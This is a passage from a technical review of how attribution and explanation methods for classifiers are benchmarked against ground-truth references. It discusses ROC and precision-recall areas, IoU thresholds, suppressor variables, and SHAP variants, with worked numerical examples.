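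Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues (2020), in *What went wrong and when?*, report a striking case. They simulated series with three measurements at each of 80 time steps and added spikes at random. The label changes from 0 to 1 at the first spike in one particular measurement, and the reference marks only that spike, so at most one of the 240 entries in a series is relevant. A network trained on these series had a model AUC of 0.99. The team compared several attribution methods, including LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered versions of the input. FIT, the team's own method, measures how much an observation explains the change in the prediction since the previous time step. The last column shows how far the model AUC fell when the team replaced the highest-scoring observations with the measurements just before them:

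| Method | Attribution AUC | Area under precision-recall curve | Drop in model AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIT | 0.968 | 0.866 | 0.323 |
| Occlusion with resampled values | 0.942 | 0.932 | 0.344 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.926 | 0.671 | 0.375 |
| LIME | 0.926 | 0.010 | 0.003 |

LIME and Integrated Gradients both have an attribution AUC of 0.926, but LIME is almost useless on these series. At that AUC, an average of 7.4% of the irrelevant entries, about 18 per series, rank above a given relevant entry. The removal test confirms that LIME missed the entries the network used.

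However, the precision-recall area may understate how well Integrated Gradients performs. Tonekaboni and colleagues explain that gradient methods highlight every spike in the relevant measurement, while only the first is marked as relevant in the reference. The network may well respond to later spikes too, since each also indicates that the label should be 1. Removing the entries ranked highest by Integrated Gradients did at least as much damage as removing those ranked highest by any other method in the table, though the results varied widely.

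### Which summary changes with rarity

Average precision also has a drawback, because its chance level is the share of relevant points. If a series has 100 relevant and 100 irrelevant points, and a method again ranks 3% of the irrelevant points above all the relevant ones, the AUC is still 0.970. Average precision, however, is now 0.90 instead of 0.14, even though the method is no better at telling relevant points from irrelevant ones.

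In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024) argue for the ROC area mainly on the grounds that it does not depend on the share of positives. A random ranking gets 0.5 whatever that share is. In their simulations, a classifier of fixed skill kept the same ROC area whether positives made up 1%, 10% or 50% of the data, while its precision-recall area changed drastically.

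This holds only if the additional irrelevant points are like the ones already there. Suppose the first recording had only 1,000 points, with the same 300 irrelevant points ranked highest, the same 100 relevant ones next, and 600 more irrelevant ones below. Its AUC would be 600/900, or 0.667. Adding 9,000 flat points from a time when the sensor was switched off, all with the lowest score, raises the AUC to 0.970. The first 400 places in the ranking do not change, and average precision stays at 0.14. Richardson and colleagues found the same effect when they added copies of the lowest-scoring negative to data on where antibodies bind. Long quiet stretches can easily have this effect in attribution benchmarks, so a high AUC may partly reflect how much empty recording the researchers included.

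McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, argue that the rarity of relevant items is the wrong basis for choosing between AUC and average precision. They consider the smallest improvement to a ranking, in which a relevant item swaps places with the irrelevant item just above it. In the 10,000-point series, each swap adds 1/990,000 to the AUC. Moving the highest-ranked relevant point from rank 2 to rank 1 adds 0.005 to average precision, but moving it from rank 301 to rank 300 adds only about 0.0000001. Average precision therefore suits a user who will look only at the top of the ranking, as most people do with an explanation.

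The varying chance level also matters less when researchers compare methods on the same series with the same reference, because the share of relevant points is the same for every method. It matters when they compare scores across datasets, or across classes whose patterns differ in length.

Richardson and colleagues suggest a compromise for users who care about the top of the ranking. They compute the ROC area only up to a chosen FPR and rescale it so that chance is still 0.5. With a limit of 0.1, the method in the 10,000-point example gets 0.84. With a limit of 0.01, which allows 99 false alarms, it gets 0.50, no better than chance. The limit must therefore match the number of false alarms a user would tolerate, and in long series even 0.1 allows many.

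Time-series researchers often choose precision. *CoLaX* (2026), which presents a method for explaining time-series classifiers, reports areas under the precision, recall and precision-recall curves where a reference exists. Where none exists, it reports the classifier's ROC area with parts of the input hidden, which is a model AUC, not an attribution AUC.

### When two tests favour different classes

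Baer and colleagues used the area under the precision-recall curve to study whether attribution methods do better on one class than on another. Each of their artificial series had 150 points of random noise, to which they added one pattern at a random position: a raised level, a pulse, a sine wave or a rising trend. In four datasets, the pattern was twice as strong in class 1 as in class 0 and covered 60 points in both. In the other four, it was equally strong in both classes but covered 30 points in class 0 and 60 in class 1.

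Two convolutional networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, were trained on 1,000 series per dataset. Both had an accuracy of at least 0.9 on every dataset, except that InceptionTime reached only 0.72 on pulses of different strengths. The attribution methods were gradients, Integrated Gradients and feature occlusion, which replaces part of the input and measures the change in the output.

Because the share of relevant points was 20% in some series and 40% in others, the researchers normalized the area:

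normalized area = (area − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence),

where prevalence is the share of relevant points. Chance is then 0 and a perfect ranking gets 1. This fixes the two ends of the scale but not the values in between. Suppose a method ranks 10% of the irrelevant points above all the relevant ones. Its average precision is 0.51 if the pattern covers 30 points and 0.70 if it covers 60, which normalize to 0.39 and 0.50. The longer pattern still gets the higher score for an equally good separation. Richardson and colleagues tested the same correction in their simulations and found that it doesn't remove the effect of prevalence.

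For the second test, the researchers replaced points with zeros or noise and measured the model's confidence in its prediction. The degradation score is

DS = (1/m) × Σᵢ (low(i) − high(i)),

where high(i) is the confidence after replacing the i highest-scoring points, low(i) is the confidence after replacing the i lowest-scoring ones, and m is the length of the pattern. A good attribution should have a high DS, because replacing its top points should do more damage.

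The two tests disagreed about which class had the better attributions. The normalized area favoured class 1 in seven of eight datasets, and the degradation score favoured class 0 in six. The bias towards longer patterns can't be the whole explanation, since class 1 also scored higher in all four datasets with patterns of equal length. These are the results for ResNet on sine waves of different strengths, with zeros as the replacement:

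| Method | Normalized area: class 0 | Normalized area: class 1 | DS: class 0 | DS: class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | 0.219 | 0.357 | 0.511 | 0.043 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.170 | 0.262 | 0.778 | −0.067 |
| Feature occlusion | 0.308 | 0.681 | 0.561 | 0.231 |

On class 0, Integrated Gradients is the worst method by normalized area and the best by degradation score. Its normalized area of 0.170 corresponds to an ordinary area of 0.50, compared with 0.40 for chance. Its top points are therefore only slightly more likely than average to lie on the wave, but replacing them greatly changes the prediction.

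One possible reason is that the network uses points outside the wave. The researchers standardized the series before training. If they divided each series by its own standard deviation, the background noise would help distinguish the classes. A sine wave of strength 1 over 40% of the series raises the variance from 1 to 1.2, and one of strength 2 raises it to 1.8, so after the division the noise outside the wave is about 22% larger in class 0 than in class 1. The network could then treat quieter noise as a sign of class 1. If it did, replacing noisy points with zeros would push its prediction for a class 0 series towards class 1 but leave its prediction for a class 1 series unchanged, which fits the degradation scores in the table. Those points would be irrelevant according to the reference.

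This is only a hypothesis, and retraining the networks on series without the scaling would test it, but Baer later warned about this kind of difference in signal statistics. ResNet's accuracy of 0.997 on this dataset doesn't rule out the hypothesis, because a network can combine the clue with the wave itself.

The replacement test may also be at fault. A strong wave repeats its information many times, so the network may still recognize it after losing a few dozen points. The degradation score would then be low even if the attribution were correct. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025), an earlier study by the same team, found that the effect of replacing points varied between classes on four other datasets. The replacement strategies that worked best overall often produced the largest differences between classes, so choosing the strategy with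 the best average result doesn't solve the problem.

Baer and colleagues conclude that attribution methods really do perform differently across classes, because the differences also appear in the scores against the reference. This follows only if the agreement assumption holds equally well for both classes. If the network relies on the planted pattern more in class 1 than in class 0, a method that is equally faithful to the network in both classes will still score higher on class 1. A conflict between the two tests is a good reason to examine the network before blaming the attribution method, although it doesn't prove that the assumption is false.

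### One threshold or nineteen

Some researchers use neither area and measure how well the highlighted region overlaps the reference. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), another name for the Jaccard index that Agarwal and colleagues used on graphs. It requires a threshold, and Aksoy (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, shows how much depends on it. The study used 500 photographs of skin lesions, a network trained to recognize melanoma, and outlines of the lesions as the reference. Aksoy scaled each attribution map to run from 0 to 1 and computed the IoU at 19 thresholds from 0.05 to 0.95. The area under the resulting curve is the AUC-IoU:

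| Method | IoU at 0.3 | IoU at 0.5 | IoU at 0.7 | AUC-IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XRAI | 0.278 | 0.233 | 0.148 | 0.184 |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 0.198 | 0.110 | 0.054 | 0.117 |
| GradCAM | 0.186 | 0.127 | 0.067 | 0.115 |
| LIME | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.157 | 0.141 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.090 | 0.042 | 0.020 | 0.061 |

LIME ranks fourth at a threshold of 0.3, second at 0.5 and first at 0.7, so a researcher could make it look mediocre or excellent by choosing the threshold. Aksoy's most dramatic figure, a swing of 236 percentage points for Integrated Gradients, is less informative because that method ranks last at all three thresholds. The swing comes from comparing the IoU at single thresholds with the AUC-IoU. LIME's AUC-IoU is 10% below its IoU only because the thresholds span a range of 0.9 instead of 1.

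The AUC-IoU doesn't require choosing a threshold. It also doesn't count correctly rejected features, so adding empty background doesn't raise it. In the 10,000-point example, the IoU peaks at 0.25, when the top 400 points are selected.

Unlike the ROC area, the AUC-IoU depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Suppose four pixels are relevant and all others score 0. If all four score 1, the AUC-IoU is 0.90, the highest possible value. If one scores 1 and the other three score 0.33, it is only 0.43, although the ranking is still perfect. A user may want this lower value, because the second map makes three of the four relevant pixels hard to see. But a researcher can also change the result by rescaling the map, for example by taking square roots of the scores.

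IoU also depends on the size of the marked region. Selecting a random half of an image gives an IoU of about 0.05 if the lesion covers 5% of the image and 0.17 if it covers 20%. Aksoy reports that GradCAM's AUC-IoU rises from 0.046 on small lesions to 0.171 on large ones and recommends choosing methods according to lesion size, but part of that rise probably comes from IoU's dependence on region size.

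None of these summaries helps if the reference is wrong. Suppose the model in the 10,000-point example actually uses the 300 points that the method ranks first and not the 100 that the reference marks. The method has then ranked the right points first, but its average precision is 0.14 and its IoU is at most 0.25. The ordinary AUC of 0.970 is the least misleading of the three, but only because the 300 disputed points barely affect it. Aksoy's network missed 40% of the melanomas, so there is little reason to assume that it always used the lesion as outlined.

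### A reference taken from the model's behaviour

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, change the reference as well as the summary. Their approach, SAIG (Synthetic Artificial Intelligence Ground Truth), starts from computer-generated pictures of birds with separate parts, such as wings, tail and beak. They reduce each bird to a silhouette, trace its outline, and record the distance from each point of the outline to the centre, which gives a time series of up to 1,251 points.

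The importance of the wings is the change in the model's output when the wings are removed from the picture and a new series is produced from it. Every point on the wings gets this value. The original bird dataset includes birds with missing parts in its training data, so that the altered inputs are familiar to the model.

This reference doesn't require the model to use what the designers intended. The time-series model's F1 score was 0.63, which would be a serious problem if the reference were a planted pattern, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that some parts of the input affect even an inaccurate model's output. They still have to assume that the change in output measures the importance of the removed part. Removing a wing usually changes the length of the outline, which shifts the points after it, and the shift may also affect the output.

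The researchers compared attribution scores with this reference using AUC-Borji, a variant of the ROC area from eye-movement research that uses a random sample of points as negatives instead of the irrelevant points. They chose it to reduce the advantage of methods that favour the centre, but Bylinskii and colleagues describe it as an approximation of the ordinary AUC. The shuffled AUC is the variant that penalizes a preference for the centre. It draws its negatives from places where people looked in other images. For time series, the negatives would come from positions that are relevant in other series. A method that always highlights the same positions would then score about 0.5.

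Random sampling also lowers the best possible score, because some of the sampled points are relevant. If a share p of all points is relevant, the expected value is

AUC-Borji = (1 − p) × AUC + p/2.

The loss is negligible when few points are relevant. With p at 1%, a perfect ranking still scores 0.995. But in SAIG's series every point lies on some part of the bird, and p may be large. With p at 50%, a perfect ranking scores only 0.75.

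This makes the results hard to interpret. RISE, which hides random stretches of the series and records how the output changes, scored highest at 0.709, followed by LIME at 0.646. A score of 0.709 corresponds to an ordinary AUC of 0.92 if half of the points are relevant, but 0.73 if a tenth are. KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values for single points, got 0.500 with a standard deviation of 0.003. Assigning random scores to the points would produce more variation than that, so KernelSHAP probably gave nearly all points the same score.

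The reference can also be wrong about individual points. If the model recognizes a wing by its tip, removing the whole wing changes the output, and SAIG marks every point along the wing as equally important. A faithful method that highlights only the tip then scores lower than one that highlights the entire wing.

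## Linear data in which a useful feature is unrelated to the label

Most of the benchmarks so far were designed to make the model use the features that are marked in the reference. But in some datasets, the best possible model must also use a feature that has no statistical relation to the label. Such a feature, called a suppressor variable, helps the model by cancelling noise in another feature. Researchers disagree about whether an attribution method should highlight it, because some count a feature as relevant only if it is related to the label in the data, while others count it as relevant if the model uses it.

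*Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (Wilming, Budding et al., 2023) gives a medical example. Suppose a physiological marker indicates a disease that is equally common in men and women, but the marker's normal level differs between the sexes. A patient's sex alone doesn't help predict the disease, but a model that uses it can subtract the normal level for that sex from the marker and diagnose more accurately. A clinician who sees that sex influenced the diagnosis may wrongly conclude that one sex gets the disease more often.

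### A perfect model with two features

Wilming and colleagues reduce the problem to two features. With one choice of coefficients, these are

x₁ = signal + 2 × noise

x₂ = noise,

and the label is the signal, which is either 1 or −1. The model x₁ − 2x₂ is always right because the noise cancels. If the signal is 1 and the noise is −1.5, for example, x₁ is −2, which on its own would suggest the wrong label, but the model's output is −2 + 3 = 1. If the noise follows a standard normal distribution, the sign of x₁ gives the right label 69% of the time, and x₂ alone is no better than a coin toss.

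The simplest attribution scores for a linear model are the absolute values of its weights, here 1 for x₁ and 2 for x₂. These scores are faithful to the model, but their AUC depends on the reference. If the reference marks only features related to the label as relevant, x₁ is relevant and x₂ is not, so the AUC is 0, the worst possible. If it marks every feature the model uses, both are relevant and the AUC is undefined, because there are no irrelevant features. Adding a third feature that the model ignores makes the AUC defined in both cases. The scores 1, 2 and 0 then have an AUC of 0.5 with the first reference and 1.0 with the second.

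The AUC of 0 also depends on the units of measurement. If x₂ were 10 × noise, the perfect model would be x₁ − 0.2x₂. It would make the same predictions, but x₁ would have the larger weight and the AUC would be 1. SHAP's usual score for a feature in a linear model doesn't depend on units, because it is the weight times the feature's distance from its average. But x₂ still gets the larger absolute SHAP value whenever the noise is opposite in sign to the signal and larger than 0.25 in absolute value. SHAP's average AUC is 0.60.

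Here, a model's high accuracy is evidence against the agreement assumption, whereas in earlier benchmarks it was at least some evidence for it. A model that uses only x₁ satisfies the assumption exactly but is right only 69% of the time, and any model that is always right must use x₂.

### The 64-pixel benchmark

Wilming and colleagues built the same conflict into images of 8 × 8 pixels. Each image is a weighted sum,

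x = λ₁ a y + λ₂ d ρ + λ₃ η,

where y is the label (1 or −1), a is the signal pattern, d is a distractor pattern, ρ is a random number that sets the distractor's strength, and η is noise that is correlated across pixels. The signal occupies one patch in the upper left corner and another in the lower left. The distractor overlaps the signal in the upper left and also covers a patch in the upper right. That last patch is unrelated to the label, but it shows a classifier how much distractor to subtract from the upper left. The reference marks only the pixels of the signal pattern.

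The researchers set the signal strength λ₁ to 0, 0.02, 0.04, 0.06 or 0.08 and split the remaining weight equally between the distractor and the noise. For each strength, they generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images and used 800 images from each for training. They trained two versions of logistic regression, a linear classifier, and built one as a single-layer neural network because some attribution methods work only on networks. Accuracy on new images rose from chance at λ₁ = 0 to nearly perfect at λ₁ = 0.08.

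Besides gradients, LIME and SHAP, the comparison included several methods that are new here:

- Permutation importance and empirical model reliance shuffle one feature across the dataset and measure how much the model's errors increase.
- Anchors looks for a small set of features that is enough to keep the prediction stable.
- Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and deep Taylor decomposition pass the prediction back through the network and divide it among the inputs.
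- Pattern scores each feature by its covariance with the model's output. PatternNet and PatternAttribution extend this idea to networks with several layers.
- FIRM measures how much the model's average output varies with a feature. For these data it is equivalent to Pattern, apart from a rescaling of each feature.

The researchers took the absolute value of each score and computed the AUC. They also computed the precision at the lowest threshold that rejects at least 90% of the irrelevant pixels. This precision hardly penalizes a map for leaving out marked pixels that the classifier may not need.

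Without a signal, every method had an AUC of about 0.5, as expected. At strengths of 0.04 and 0.08, the methods differed widely. The median AUCs of LIME, permutation importance and empirical model reliance levelled off at about 0.6. SHAP, LRP and deep Taylor decomposition did moderately well, and Anchors did poorly. Pattern, FIRM, PatternNet and PatternAttribution were consistently the best, with AUCs close to 1 at a strength of 0.08. Some of the weaker methods highlight only a few pixels, which lowers their AUC. This explains only part of the gap, because the methods ranked similarly on precision.

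Some methods may have scored low even though they described the classifier accurately. Permutation importance, empirical model reliance and LRP gave much more weight to the upper right patch, which contains only the distractor, than to the lower left patch, which contains only the signal. Wilming and colleagues infer that these methods mainly show how the classifier extracts the signal rather than where the signal is. That information would be useful to someone who wants to understand the classifier.

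The benchmark cannot show which method describes the classifier best. The noise is correlated across all 64 pixels, and training does not push weights towards zero, so the classifier gives practically every pixel some weight. A reference that marked the pixels it uses would mark all of them, and the AUC would be undefined, as in the two-feature case.

In a harder version, the researchers removed the signal from the lower left, which left 8 relevant and 56 irrelevant pixels. The classifier then had to rely more on the upper right patch. For the methods that assign importance to suppressors, precision fell sharply, but the AUC fell less. Suppose the upper right patch also has eight pixels, and a method gives the same positive score to both patches and 0 to everything else. Its AUC is 52/56, or 0.93, although it does not distinguish the signal from the suppressors. Its average precision is 0.5.

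### Why the data's covariance helps

Pattern multiplies the model's weights by the covariance matrix of the features. In the two-feature example, x₁ has a variance of 5, x₂ has a variance of 1, and their covariance is 2. The weights are 1 and −2, so

score of x₁ = 5 × 1 + 2 × (−2) = 1

score of x₂ = 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.

When x₂ is high, x₁ tends to be high because both contain the same noise. The model's output rises with x₁ and falls with x₂, so the two effects cancel. A method based only on the weights accounts for the −2 weight on x₂ but not for this cancellation.

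The cancellation depends on the model. If a model uses only x₁, its weights are 1 and 0, and Pattern gives scores of 5 and 2. The score of 2 for x₂ is wrong on either definition of relevance, because x₂ is unrelated to the label and the model doesn't use it.

Scoring features by their covariance with the label instead would give 1 and 0 for every model. This method would get a perfect AUC in the benchmark but, like the edge detector, would provide no information about the model. PatternNet and PatternAttribution may have a milder form of this problem. Their maps for a single image closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the image. The researchers suspect that the statistics of the training data dominate these maps.

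### Exact scores for two features

A follow-up paper, *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023), derives the scores of many methods for a similar problem. Here x₁ is the label plus noise, x₂ is only noise, and the two noise terms have standard deviations s₁ and s₂ and a correlation of c. In the best linear model, x₁ has a weight of α and x₂ has a weight of −αcs₁/s₂. For some values of c, s₁ and s₂, the weight of the suppressor x₂ is more than twice that of x₁ in magnitude.

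Gradients, LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and permutation importance assign importance to the suppressor when the noise is correlated. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest change to an input that would change the prediction. Pattern, FIRM and a variant of Shapley values based on the share of variance explained assign it exactly zero importance. Wilming and colleagues say these methods succeed because they use the correlations in the data. Using correlations is not sufficient, though, because a version of SHAP that accounts for them still assigns importance to the suppressor.

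Permutation importance shows that a perfect AUC does not mean that a method has ignored the suppressor. Its scores are

score of x₁ = 2α + 2α²c²s₁²

score of x₂ = 2α²c²s₁²,

where the weights are scaled so that their squares add up to 1. The score of x₁ is always higher by 2α, so the AUC is always 1. But if c is 0.8, s₁² is 0.8 and s₂² is 0.5, the scores are 1.91 and 0.51. The suppressor gets more than a quarter as much credit as x₁.

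The paper also shows that methods score better on feature-removal tests when they assign importance to suppressors. In the earlier example, replacing x₂ with 0 lowers the accuracy of the model x₁ − 2x₂ from 100% to 69%, so the test counts x₂ as important. Wilming and colleagues consider this a flaw in the tests, but the result is correct if the goal is to find which features the model uses.

### Tetrominoes on noisy backgrounds

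Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, extended the benchmark to problems that a linear model cannot solve. Their images have 64 × 64 pixels and contain tetrominoes, shapes made of four squares, in the form of a T or an L. There are four tasks:

- In the linear task, one class has a T near the top left and the other an L near the bottom right.
- In the multiplicative task, the shapes are in the same places but scale the background's brightness values instead of adding to them.
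- In the movement task, the shapes appear at random positions and rotations.
- In the combination task, every image contains both shapes, each either added to the background or subtracted from it. One class has both added or both subtracted, and the other has one of each.

The background was independent noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so the pixels next to a shape reveal the noise underneath it and act as suppressors. The team trained a linear classifier and two kinds of neural network, then tested 16 attribution methods on images that the models classified correctly.

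They used other measures instead of AUC. One was the share of the total attribution that fell on the reference pixels, much like the measure Zhou and colleagues used for watermarks. Another was the earth mover's distance, which measures how far the attribution would have to move to match the reference.

Most methods did worse on smoothed noise than on independent noise. With smoothed noise, an edge detector outperformed nearly all of them in the movement and combination tasks. PatternNet and PatternAttribution did well in the linear task and best of all in the combination task, where the shapes stay in place, but they did worse when the shapes moved. Networks with similar accuracy could have very different attributions. As a remedy for non-linear models, *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) proposes converting the output of LIME or a SHAP variant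 into a map similar to Pattern's.

Clark and colleagues blame the lower scores on suppressors in the smoothed background. This is plausible, but it doesn't show that the attributions were wrong about the networks, which may well have used those pixels to remove noise.

The combination task also shows a problem with defining relevance by a pixel's relation to the label. Each shape is added to half of the images in each class and subtracted from the other half, so no single pixel is related to the label. Under the definition used in the 64-pixel benchmark, no pixel would be relevant. Clark and colleagues mark both shapes as relevant, which is sensible because the label depends on their combination.

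However, a network needs the T to interpret the L, just as the linear model in the two-feature example needs x₂ to interpret x₁. The T is added or subtracted at random, and the L's sign is the T's sign multiplied by the label (1 or −1). The benchmark counts the T as relevant, but if the label and the T's sign were added instead of multiplied, the T would be a suppressor and count as irrelevant.

### The case for features related to the label

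In *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024, revised April 2026), Haufe, Wilming and colleagues argue that users take a highlighted feature to be related to the outcome, so a suppressor could mislead them. A doctor checking whether a model relies on known symptoms might reject a good model for using a feature unrelated to the disease. A scientist looking for genes that might be involved in a disease might spend years studying the wrong one. They therefore propose a minimum requirement for these purposes, the statistical association property, under which a feature may get a nonzero score only if it is statistically related to the label.

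In one of their examples, a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. The model may be using sex to predict job performance, or it may be removing the influence of sex from other features so that its output no longer depends on sex. An attribution score does not distinguish between these two uses. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) makes a similar point about a loan model that uses age only to remove age-related effects from other features.

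Haufe and colleagues also question what it means for a model to use a feature. The model's output, x₁ − 2x₂, always equals the signal, so it is statistically independent of x₂. Changing x₂ alone changes the output, but in the data x₂ never changes alone, because x₁ contains the same noise.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, go further and argue that checking each feature's own relation to the label is not enough, because some features are informative only in combination. They consider a diabetes test in which the patient has ignored the instruction not to eat breakfast. Blood glucose is

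glucose = 85 + 0.4 × carbohydrates + 40 × diabetes + noise,

where diabetes is 1 or 0 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10. A reading of 125 almost certainly means diabetes if the patient ate no carbohydrates, but 100 units of carbohydrates would explain it without diabetes. Shapley values based on the data therefore make carbohydrates look protective, although a large breakfast does not prevent diabetes.

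Martin and Haufe instead propose calculating what would happen if someone set the glucose level from outside. Breakfast and diabetes would no longer affect that level, so the score for carbohydrates is zero. The calculation requires knowing which variables cause which, and this information is not in the data or the model.

### The case for features the model uses

Suppose a hospital uses a model based on glucose and breakfast, and a patient who ate breakfast says they didn't. The model then receives a high glucose level with no breakfast to explain it and predicts diabetes. An engineer investigating the error needs an explanation that shows the model's reliance on breakfast, even though breakfast is unrelated to the disease. The example also answers the objection that x₂ never changes alone, which is true in the training data but not after deployment, when a patient can lie or a sensor can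 fail.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) gave the two positions their usual names in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, which discusses how SHAP should fill in the features missing from a combination. The interventional version ignores how those features relate to the known ones, so it may create impossible inputs. The observational version fills in values that normally accompany the known ones. When Chen and colleagues trained a linear model to predict deaths without using body mass index, the interventional version gave that feature no credit. The observational version gave it some, because body mass index is correlated with features that the model used.

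They recommend choosing a method based on what the explanation is for. For example, a rejected loan applicant wants to know what would change the bank's decision, so the explanation should be true to the model. In their loan experiment, setting an applicant's highest-scoring features to the average lowered the predicted risk much faster when the features were ranked by interventional scores. This result was guaranteed because a feature's interventional score in a linear model is exactly the change in output from setting that feature to its average.

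A biologist cares more about the disease than about the model. In a simulation where 40 of 1,000 genes determined drug response, the observational scores identified more of the 40. Chen and colleagues still consider it best to be true to the model in most applications, where the goal is to explain the model itself.

Scores that are true to the data in this sense can still credit suppressors. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 0.5, x₁ is 2 and x₂ is 0.5. The interventional scores are 2 and −1, and the observational scores are 0.73 and 0.27. The observational version still credits x₂ because x₁ alone does not fully determine the label, but x₁ and x₂ together do. Haufe and colleagues would therefore reject both versions.

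Recent papers that take the model-centred view often limit it to particular purposes. Sarpong and Commey recommend interventional Shapley values for debugging a model or finding out how it works, and observational ones for measuring predictive importance. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) counts a feature as important if the model performs worse without it, a test that suppressors pass. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation shows what the model relies on, but cannot by itself justify claims about how the phenomenon works.

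Haufe and colleagues could accept that last point, and they concede that a developer may want a list of all the features a model uses, for example to remove the features it doesn't use. The remaining disagreement is mostly about which purpose should be the default.

### Five meanings of relevance

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, treat the competing definitions as answers to different questions. They distinguish several ways in which a feature can be irrelevant. Applied to x₂ in the two-feature example, their distinctions give these answers:

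| Kind of relevance | Question | Is x₂ relevant? |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | Does x₂ alone carry information about the label? | No |
| Conditional | Does x₂ add information once x₁ is known? | Yes |
| Risk-based | Does the best possible model get worse without x₂? | Yes |
| Functional | Does the model's output change if x₂ alone changes? | Yes |
| Causal | Would changing x₂ change the label? | No |

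The 64-pixel benchmark uses marginal relevance, while gradients and LIME measure functional relevance. Raskutti and colleagues advise against comparing methods in a benchmark unless they target the same kind of relevance. By that standard, Pattern's ranking above LIME means that it is better at finding pixels related to the label, not that it is a better guide to the classifier.

Wilming and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches by keeping only features that are related to the label and that an ordinary attribution method highlights. In the two-feature example, this would keep only x₁ and hide the model's dependence on x₂. Listing the two sets separately would be more informative, because it would show users that the model relies on x₂ and that x₂ alone is unrelated to the label.

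## References obtained by perturbing the model's own inputs

A researcher can also test how a model responds to a feature by changing that feature slightly and running the model again. Labels based on these responses describe the model itself, even if it learned something its designers did not intend. The bird benchmark SAIG used a similar idea but removed whole parts of a bird instead of slightly changing one feature at a time.

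In *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) graded five attribution methods against labels of this kind. They also proved that, in the worst case, a user who sees SHAP or Integrated Gradients scores can predict the model's responses no better than by guessing.

### Two labels for each feature

The experiment covered eight datasets of tables and images. The team trained ten networks on each dataset and used 20 test inputs. For each feature of an input, they made 20 copies that differed from the input only in that feature, by at most 10% of the feature's range. The network's outputs on these copies determined two labels:

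- The direction label is positive if raising the feature raises the output. Enouen and Liu (2025), in *InstaSHAP*, restate the underlying definition, which compares the average output for values just above the current one with the average for values just below it. A rejected loan applicant needs this information to know what to change.
- The variation label is positive if the output varies more across the feature's copies than it does for 80% of the features. An engineer could use it to check whether a network relies on something it should ignore.

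The researchers thresholded the signed attribution scores for the direction label, since a user would take a positive score to mean the feature pushes the output up. They thresholded the absolute values for the variation label, and used forty thresholds to plot each ROC curve.

The agreement assumption holds here by construction, because the labels are derived from the network's own behavior. But each label captures only one aspect of how the network uses a feature. The direction label is negative for a feature that strongly lowers the output, although the network clearly uses that feature. The variation label depends on how a feature compares with the others, so about a fifth of the features are labeled positive even if the network uses eight out of ten.

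The labels also depend on how far the researcher moves a feature. Suppose a model approves loans at incomes of 50,000 or more, incomes range from 0 to 100,000, and an applicant earns 46,000. Changes of up to 1% of the range never affect the decision, but changes of up to 10% can. Twenty copies may also be too few. For an applicant who earns 41,000, only 5% of the changes within the 10% limit reach the cutoff, so there is a 36% chance that all 20 random copies miss it and the reference wrongly shows no response.

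Bilodeau and colleagues plot the ROC curves but do not report AUC. Across the tabular and image data, the curves for SHAP and Integrated Gradients were often close to the diagonal, where random scores would fall. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did better in some cases.

### A linear model is enough to produce the diagonal

SHAP can do just as badly on a linear model, so such results don't require the complexity of a neural network. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP score is its weight multiplied by the difference between its value and the average. Suppose income has a positive weight and an applicant earns less than average. SHAP gives income a negative score because the output is lower than it would be with an average income. But a higher income would still raise the output, so the direction label is positive.

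For an applicant who earns more than average, the score and the label agree. If all features are spread symmetrically around their averages, agreements and disagreements balance, and SHAP's AUC for direction is exactly 0.5. With the same model and attribution method, the AUC would be 1 on a set of applicants who are above average in every feature and 0 on a set who are below average in every feature.

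SHAP does better on the variation label, but still not well. Suppose a fifth of the features have weights of 2 or −2, the rest have weights of 1 or −1, and all values follow a standard normal distribution. The AUC is then the probability that a feature with the larger weight has the larger absolute score, which is

AUC = (2/π) × arctan(2) ≈ 0.70.

The gradient of a linear model is simply its weights, so it gets an AUC of 1 on both labels.

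In this case, a user who knows the averages can recover each feature's weight by dividing its SHAP score by the difference between the feature's value and its average. The AUC doesn't reflect this because it uses only the order of the raw scores. If Integrated Gradients were applied to a linear model with a black image as the baseline, each pixel's score would have the same sign as its weight without this correction, because no pixel can be darker than the baseline. The exception is black pixels, which would score 0.

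*Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024) found a similar mismatch in a credit dataset, again with a simple model, logistic regression. Each person's explanation listed up to four top-scoring features. Of the applicants the model rejected, 41.0% could have reversed the decision by changing one feature, but only 22.7% of the SHAP explanations included such a feature. A version of SHAP that accounted for which changes were possible raised this share to 29.7%. Part of the problem is that people can't freely change some features, such as the average age of their credit accounts. The direction label doesn't account for this, so even a perfect AUC would not guarantee useful advice.

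### The theorem in words and symbols

The theorem concerns attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores for an input add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline:

Σⱼ φⱼ(f, x) = f(x) − E[f(X)],

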